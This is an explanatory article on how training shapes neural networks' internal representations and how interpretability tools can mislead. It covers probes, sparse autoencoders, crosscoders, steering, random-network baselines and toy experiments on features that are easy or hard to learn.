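# How Pre-training and Fine-tuning Shape the Internal Representations of AI Models, and Whether Humans Can Interpret Them

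## What internal representations are and how training creates them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by along the way. Engineers start with random weights and run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs come close to those in the training data. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers. The patterns in these numbers are its internal representations, and they carry information about the input in a form that comes from training rather than from an engineer's design.

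Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behavior from its internal computations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Research of this kind predates the name. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks learn to spread a concept over several units, and in 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Researchers now mainly study language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

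### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

An activation is the number that one unit in a network produces for a given input. The activations of many units, listed in order, form an activation vector. A representation is the pattern of activations that carries information about the input.

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector it received, so that after layer *n*

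vector(*n*) = vector(*n* − 1) + attention update + MLP update.

This running vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The attention update brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) update transforms each position separately. Because the layers only add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus all updates so far, so researchers can split a model's computation into contributions from individual parts.

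A neuron is a single hidden unit in an MLP layer. It computes one activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open language models. The 7B model, one of the smaller ones, has a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide and 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, so it computes about 442,000 neuron activations for every token.

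### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry information about, such as "is a month" or "is toxic". In the simplest case, one neuron has a high activation when the feature is present and a low one otherwise. Often no single neuron behaves this way, and the feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors that involves several neurons.

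Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose they produce the following activations for four words.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| October | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| chair | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| run | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Neither unit alone separates months from other words. Unit 1 gives "chair" a value between those of April and October, and unit 2 does the same with "run". The weighted sum in the last column separates them perfectly, so the feature "is a month" lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers can change the feature by adding a multiple of this direction to a vector, which they call steering. Adding five times the direction, (3, 4), to the vector for "chair" gives (7, 1), the vector for October, so every later layer would compute what it computes for October. Ablation does the reverse by removing the part of a vector that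 lies along the direction. Removing that part from April's vector leaves (0, 0), which no longer represents a month.

In a real model the direction is unknown, so researchers look for it with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

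The best-known example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female step, and roughly the same step leads from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces how this observation grew into a general claim. The weak form of the claim is that networks represent some features as directions, and there are many examples, such as sentiment in film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the relation of a country to its capital. The strong form, that networks represent all features this way, is false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle. Word analogies are also less regular than the "king" and "queen" example suggests. One widely used set of word vectors solved 75%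 of analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

Many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In the mathematical model of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), dispute how polysemantic the neurons are.

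### What each stage of training optimizes

Pre-training gives a language model most of its knowledge. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, the number that training reduces, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss falls from about 2.3 at *p* = 0.1 to about 0.7 at *p* = 0.5. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The K2 Team trained four of their models this way on 22 trillion tokens. The text came from the web, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and other models had generated about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data.

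Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Many developers then add mid-training, which uses the same objective on more carefully selected data. Mid-training for the largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion tokens and increased the length of the training passages from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, and it has three main forms.

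Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but on different text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training on pairs of a prompt and a good response.

Preference tuning starts from pairs of answers in which one is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization uses the pairs to adjust the language model's weights directly, without a reward model, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

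Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgment with a fixed rule, such as a check that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five separate copies of their largest model on search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the weights were updated to make successful behavior more likely. The team then merged the weights of the five copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists a different order, with supervised fine-tuning first, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. Both projects released saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from every major stage, so outsiders can examine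 how the internals change between stages.

Each of these objectives scores a token's probability, a comparison between two answers, or the result of a task. None of them scores the model's activations, which change during training only because the weights that produce them change. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers therefore need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

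### Many arrangements, one behavior

An objective that scores only outputs does not determine the internal representation, even indirectly, because different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. In the month example, rotating every vector in the table by 90 degrees changes (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), so April becomes (−4, 3) and October becomes (−1, 7). If the next layer weights the two units by −0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.6 and 0.8, it still obtains 5, 5, 0 and 0, even though every activation has changed.

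Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, W₁, to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix, W₂, to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The hidden activations can take almost any arrangement without affecting the output. In a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that gave correct answers while the items' hidden activation vectors, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant.

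They also found that this freedom disappears when the weights are kept as small as possible, or when the output has to stay stable despite noise in the weights. Under either condition, the similarities between hidden vectors have to reflect the task, which rules out the elephant. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not remove the freedom. Since many training recipes penalize large weights, this is a first hint that training may favor some arrangements over others. The proofs cover only linear networks, although simulations with nonlinear ones agreed.

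Barez and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's whole residual stream preserves the computation if the surrounding weights are changed to match, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Inside an MLP layer, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would generally change the result. This is one reason to treat individual neurons as units of study.

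Two networks with the same behavior can differ internally by much more than a rotation, which preserves both the information and its layout. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two networks that each take the coordinates of a pixel and return its color, so that a network's whole behavior is a single picture, in this case a skull. One network evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the program bred variations of them. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same picture. Because the input is only a position, the activation of each hidden neuron is also a picture, and these pictures show how each network builds the skull. The evolved network built it from orderly parts, with each regularity in one place. The trained network split the same regularities into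 disconnected fragments and mixed them with unrelated ones. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the evolved network was far better at changing one aspect of the image at a time. They hypothesize that large language models are fragmented in the same way as the trained network, but a comparison based on one simple picture is weak evidence for this.

Homomorphic encryption, an extreme case, allows a computer to calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use it to show that a system can compute with information that no straightforward method could read from its internal states. They also note that such calculation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical constraints like this push learning systems toward simpler formats. The order of learning also affects how prominently a network represents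 a property. In a small network trained to report one simple and one complex property of its input, the simple property accounted for over half of the variation in the last hidden layer and the complex one for about 5%, though the network computed both without error. The gap was narrower when the network was trained on the complex property first.

The training objective doesn't specify how a model arranges its internal representations, but gradient descent still produces a particular arrangement. This raises the questions of what determines which arrangement a training run produces and whether people can understand it.

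Even a single trained network can support several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork. Many subnetworks reproduced the behavior perfectly, each allowed several readings of what its neurons computed, and two different algorithms both got perfect scores on the field's standard causal test. Larger models have this problem too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that two ways of disabling groups of neurons in pre-trained language models, setting their activations to zero and replacing them with resampled values, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

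### Four senses of "interpretable"

Researchers may mean different things when they call a representation interpretable. Most uses of the word fall into four senses, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

1. Decodable: one can read the feature from the activations.
2. Causal: changing the feature in the activations changes the model's behavior as expected.
3. Describable: a short description predicts, on new inputs, when the feature is active.
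4. Usable: a person can use the description to check or foresee what the model does.

Decodability is the easiest to establish, but it depends on probing for the right feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones in its activations were right 62% to 75% of the time. Probes trained instead to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, but researchers had first probed for a different concept.

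Because a probe can also find information that later layers never use, Lampinen and colleagues accept a pattern of activity as a representation only if it can be decoded reliably and has the expected effect on behavior. In the month example, the second condition means that adding the month direction to the model's activity for "chair" should make the model continue the text as if it had read the name of a month.

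A direction can pass both tests and still be hard to describe. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts for which people have no word. A description may also sound right but be wrong, which can be checked by testing it on inputs its author has not seen. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "concisely describable" and "predictable" as separate properties of a neuron and tests for each.

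The usable sense depends on what a person can do with an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve another practical goal, such as more precise control. Barez and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly by taking the share of correct predictions people make about the model with the explanation and subtracting the share they make without it. An accurate description could score zero if it told people nothing they could not have guessed from the model's outputs. The score also depends on who is tested, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean little to a doctor, and vice versa.

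## How representations are measured, and where the measurements mislead

Researchers studying what a network learned in training use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for information in its activations, crosscoders to compare that information between models, and steering and ablation to test whether the network uses it. All of these methods can produce convincing results when there is nothing to find, so a result's meaning depends largely on what it is compared with.

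### Probes and control tasks

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activation vectors from one layer for inputs with known labels, such as words marked as nouns or verbs. The probe gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and picks the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe but not the network. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on.

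High accuracy may come from the probe rather than the network. If the activations merely identify each word, a probe with enough weights can memorize that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the network does not represent parts of speech. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags were random, the probe could succeed only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

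| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

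The control score depends on the representation as well as the probe, because a network that represents word identity already contains most of what a probe needs to learn random tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags. That score alone would suggest the probe was unselective, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

A probe's control has to account for the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a written chain of reasoning into another run of the model would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position.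 All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Information that the network never uses

Even a highly selective probe may find information that plays no part in the network's behavior. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units reads strings of the letters a, b and c, and its only task is to output 1 if the string starts with a and 0 if it starts with b. Let A be 1 when the string starts with a and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 when it contains a c and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 computes A + C, unit 2 computes A − C, and the output is half their sum. C cancels out of the output, but a probe can still recover it from the difference between the two units.

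| String | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output: half the sum | Probe for c: half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| acb | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bca | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe detects the letter c perfectly, but C cancels out of the output, as steering and ablation both show. In steering, adding (1, −1), the direction for c, to the vector for "ab" gives (2, 0), the vector for "acb", and leaves the output at 1. Adding (1, 1), the direction for the first letter, to the vector for "ba" changes the output from 0 to 1. In ablation, removing the c direction from the vector for "acb" gives (1, 1) and leaves the output at 1, while removing the first-letter direction gives (1, −1) and changes the output to 0.

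Trained networks can encode information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the c well above chance, though less accurately when the network had fewer hidden units. They also trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe for tense was 82.8% accurate on one of these networks, compared with 82.9% on a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Most of this information came from the network's pre-trained word vectors. When the network started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from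 guessing.

In a language model, an ablation usually shifts probabilities rather than flipping a single output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure this shift on sentences with one correct and one wrong continuation. They define

*m* = log *p*(wrong) − log *p*(correct),

and a unit's indirect effect is *m* after setting the unit to zero, minus *m* before. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.1, and that ablating a unit brings both to 0.3. Then *m* rises from about −1.8 to 0, and the effect of 1.8 means that the unit supported the correct verb.

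Interventions can miss parts of a network that contribute to its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical practice, gives a simple example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Large models contain similar backup pathways. Interventions can also produce false positives, since replacing some activations may change behavior through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

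### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to choose the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder builds its own list of candidates from unlabeled activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two parts. For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes the latents' activations *f*, and the decoder uses them to produce a reconstruction *x̂*:

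*f* = σ(W_enc *x* + b_enc)

*x̂* = W_dec *f* + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. In a common version, where each direction has length 1, training minimizes

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latent activations for each input.

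The vector for "April" from the earlier month example, (3, 4), shows what the penalty does. A dictionary with one latent for each of the two units reconstructs this vector perfectly with activations of 3 and 4, which total 7. A single latent along the month direction, (0.6, 0.8), also reconstructs it perfectly, with an activation of 5. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favors the month latent.

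The same preference for sparsity can lead an autoencoder to merge features that the network represents separately. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents can describe every colored shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If blue is (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1), which requires a total activation of 2 with separate latents but about 1.4 with a single "blue square" latent. The autoencoder may therefore learn a latent for blue squares even when the network represents color and shape independently.

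### Crosscoders

Two autoencoders trained on different models produce two separate dictionaries, with no built-in way to match their entries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a shared dictionary for this purpose. The crosscoder runs the same text through both models, A and B, and combines their activation vectors into one set of latent activations:

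*f* = ReLU(W_enc^A *x*^A + W_enc^B *x*^B + b_enc),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from the shared *f*. A latent can therefore point in different directions in the two models and still count as the same latent, because it is active on the same inputs.

The lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors, also called their norms, show how strongly it contributes to each model. The relative norm is

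‖d^B‖ / (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖).

A value near 0 marks a latent as exclusive to model A, a value near 1 as exclusive to model B, and a value near 0.5 as shared. For example, lengths of 1 in A and 3 in B give 0.75.

The sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, so a latent with length 1 in both models has a factor of 2. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the factor would be only about 1.4, which would give latents shared by both models a smaller penalty. Summing the lengths removes this advantage and makes latents exclusive to one model more likely.

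Exclusive latents are nevertheless the hardest to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that they were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated text. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so when the dictionary is too small for all the features, an exclusive latent has to cover more material to reduce the total error as much. In simulations with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. For real models, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and reduced the penalty on these to between 10% and 20% of the usual level, which made the remaining exclusive latents less active and easier to interpret. It is still unclear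 whether such latents reflect differences in how the two models compute or only in their activations.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

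Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared open Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. The second replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and the third did the same but kept the trained word vectors. As a negative control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

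For each version, they trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one, and tested whether the description helped Llama recognize the tokens that activated the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens gave similar results in the two smaller models where this was tried. But in the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

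This happens because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and most words are rare, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds to just one of them. In one random network, a latent's strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but it was described as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers than in earlier ones, while those from random models did not. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Because of the difference in later layers, they do not conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

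Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder's training. In one version, each latent's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Other versions froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on standard tests.

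| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single latents to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to model behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so the first version allows considerable learning. The results are stronger evidence against the tests than against autoencoders, because a test that barely distinguishes learned directions from nearly random ones cannot validate the learned ones.

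Causal methods can also mislead. In a common method, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether swapping those parts' activations between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. If the matching is flexible enough, a network can pass this test without implementing the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which random networks pass.

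### No single dictionary

Even when an autoencoder finds something that training created, another autoencoder may divide it differently. Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would yield a canonical set of units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

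Their completeness test added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduced the reconstruction error, the smaller autoencoder had lacked that information. If the error grew, the latent overlapped with similar ones already there and had to replace them instead. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they compared the latents' directions and counted one as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder were missing from the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest autoencoder reconstructed text containing that phrase especially badly.

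To find out whether latents could be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

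The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the larger ones contained compounds. The parts of these compounds may not be basic units either, because they come from another sparse autoencoder with the same biases and accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

Even two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same activations, can learn substantially different latents if their random starting weights differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) measures the overlap by pairing latents from two runs and counting a match when the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that separate runs can recover the same region of activation space while dividing it into different latents.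 A claim about the region may therefore hold across runs even if one about a single latent does not.

### Baselines, alternatives and uncertainty

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts with running the same analysis on randomized copies of the network. If there are *B* copies, and *k* of them score at least as high as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*).

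If four of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, *p* is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get *p* down to 0.048 if none of them matches or beats it.

This test changes how some familiar results should be interpreted. Linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, a widely studied language model, but at no layer did the results differ significantly from those for 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and remains after those vectors pass through random layers.

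Comparing a trained model with a randomized copy measures only the effect of training the parts that were randomized. In one test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. The randomized copies kept the trained word vectors and replaced only the layers after them. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better. Training therefore improved the later layers' representation of location, although much of the information was already in the word vectors. Those vectors are also a product of training, so measuring the total effect of training would require randomizing them too.

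Beating a random network is weak evidence for an explanation, so researchers also need to state which other explanations could fit. In the network with two copies of its input, the explanations "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all predict its ordinary outputs perfectly. Preferring the simplest leaves a tie between the first two. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "only B", and the same intervention on B rules out "only A". When no available experiment can distinguish between the explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them. It also recommends estimating uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis with other random seeds, data and types of intervention.

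The paper responds to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without statistical reform. It argues that many of the improvements so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical controls, introduced one case at a time. The reform would not apply to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them, or to studies of what people understand.

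With suitable comparisons, each instrument supports a specific and limited claim.

| Instrument | Useful comparison | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Random labels; randomized networks | Training made the feature easier to read from this layer | Whether the network uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | Randomized networks; restricted autoencoders; other seeds and sizes | The latent reflects structure that training created, and it recurs | Whether it is a basic unit of the network's computation |
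| Crosscoder | Other seeds; interventions in each model | The models differ in how strongly they represent a feature | Whether they compute differently |
| Steering | Random directions of equal length | Changing this direction can change the behavior | Whether the network normally relies on it |
| Ablation | Random directions; removing several parts together | The behavior depends on the removed part | What a null result means, since a backup may have taken over |

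## Experiments on small networks whose correct features are known

Nobody has a list of the features a language model should have learned, so researchers who find some of them cannot tell how many their method missed. Small networks trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem because researchers decide what the network has to compute and can then check how its activations represent each part of the answer.

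### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. They trained one output to copy a single input (the easy feature) and another to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the sum is 3, which is odd, so the answer is 1. Changing any one of the four reverses the answer, so no single input predicts it. The remaining 27 inputs were noise.

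The two features varied independently, and each determined one output. By the end of training, the network computed both outputs without error on inputs not used in training. One might expect it to represent the two features about equally strongly in its last hidden layer, since each output is a weighted sum of the activations there.

Lampinen and colleagues measured strength as variance explained. Let φ(*x*) be the activation vector for input *x*, after subtracting the average vector, and let *f*(*x*) be the feature's value, also with its average subtracted. A linear regression finds the weights *W* that bring *W f*(*x*) as close as possible to φ(*x*). Summing over test inputs,

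*R*² = 1 − Σ‖φ(*x*) − *W f*(*x*)‖² / Σ‖φ(*x*)‖².

This regression predicts the activations from the feature, while a probe does the reverse, and the two can give very different results. Suppose the features E and H are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If a layer has two units, which compute 3E and H, their variances are 9 and 1, so E explains 90% of the total variance and H explains 10%. A probe can still predict both features perfectly from the signs of the units.

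The imbalance was greater in the trained network, where the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to the 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one. A probe could already read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before training, so training did little to make it more readable but greatly increased its share of the activity.

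The network still used the hard feature despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with a feature present and absent, then shifted the activations by multiples of this difference in either direction. Shifting them along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature, but did not change its answers about the easy one unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature also took a smaller shift than reversing those about the easy one. The two-unit example shows the reason for this difference. Changing H from −1 to +1 moves the activations by 2, while the same change to E moves them by 6.

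### Where the imbalance comes from

Networks learn easy features first, which might fully explain why these features dominate their representations. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature until the network had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap between the two features narrowed, but the easy one still dominated. Training on the easy feature first made almost no difference, because the network learns it first anyway.

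Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. XOR is the simplest case. Network A below computes "X or Y" and "X and Y" and subtracts the second from the first. Network B computes "only X" and "only Y" and adds them.

| X, Y | XOR | A: "X or Y" | A: "X and Y" | B: "only X" | B: "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
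| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Network A gives the two middle inputs the same activation vector, and network B gives the first and last inputs the same vector. Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can fully convert either network's activations into the other's. This doesn't happen with a linear feature, because all the simple ways of representing it are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

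The table also shows that variance explained can understate how much of a layer's activity goes into computing a hard feature. If the four inputs are equally common, XOR explains only a third of the variance in either network, even though both hidden layers only compute XOR. The other two thirds come from the intermediate steps of that computation. To include these steps, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the feature's value in the regression with a separate label for every possible pattern of the relevant inputs. In the table, the four labels together explain all the variance.

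Neither correction closed the gap alone. When the network learned both features at once, a large gap remained even after the regression included all input patterns. With all patterns included, learning the hard feature first removed the gap, and even reversed it slightly for some hard features.

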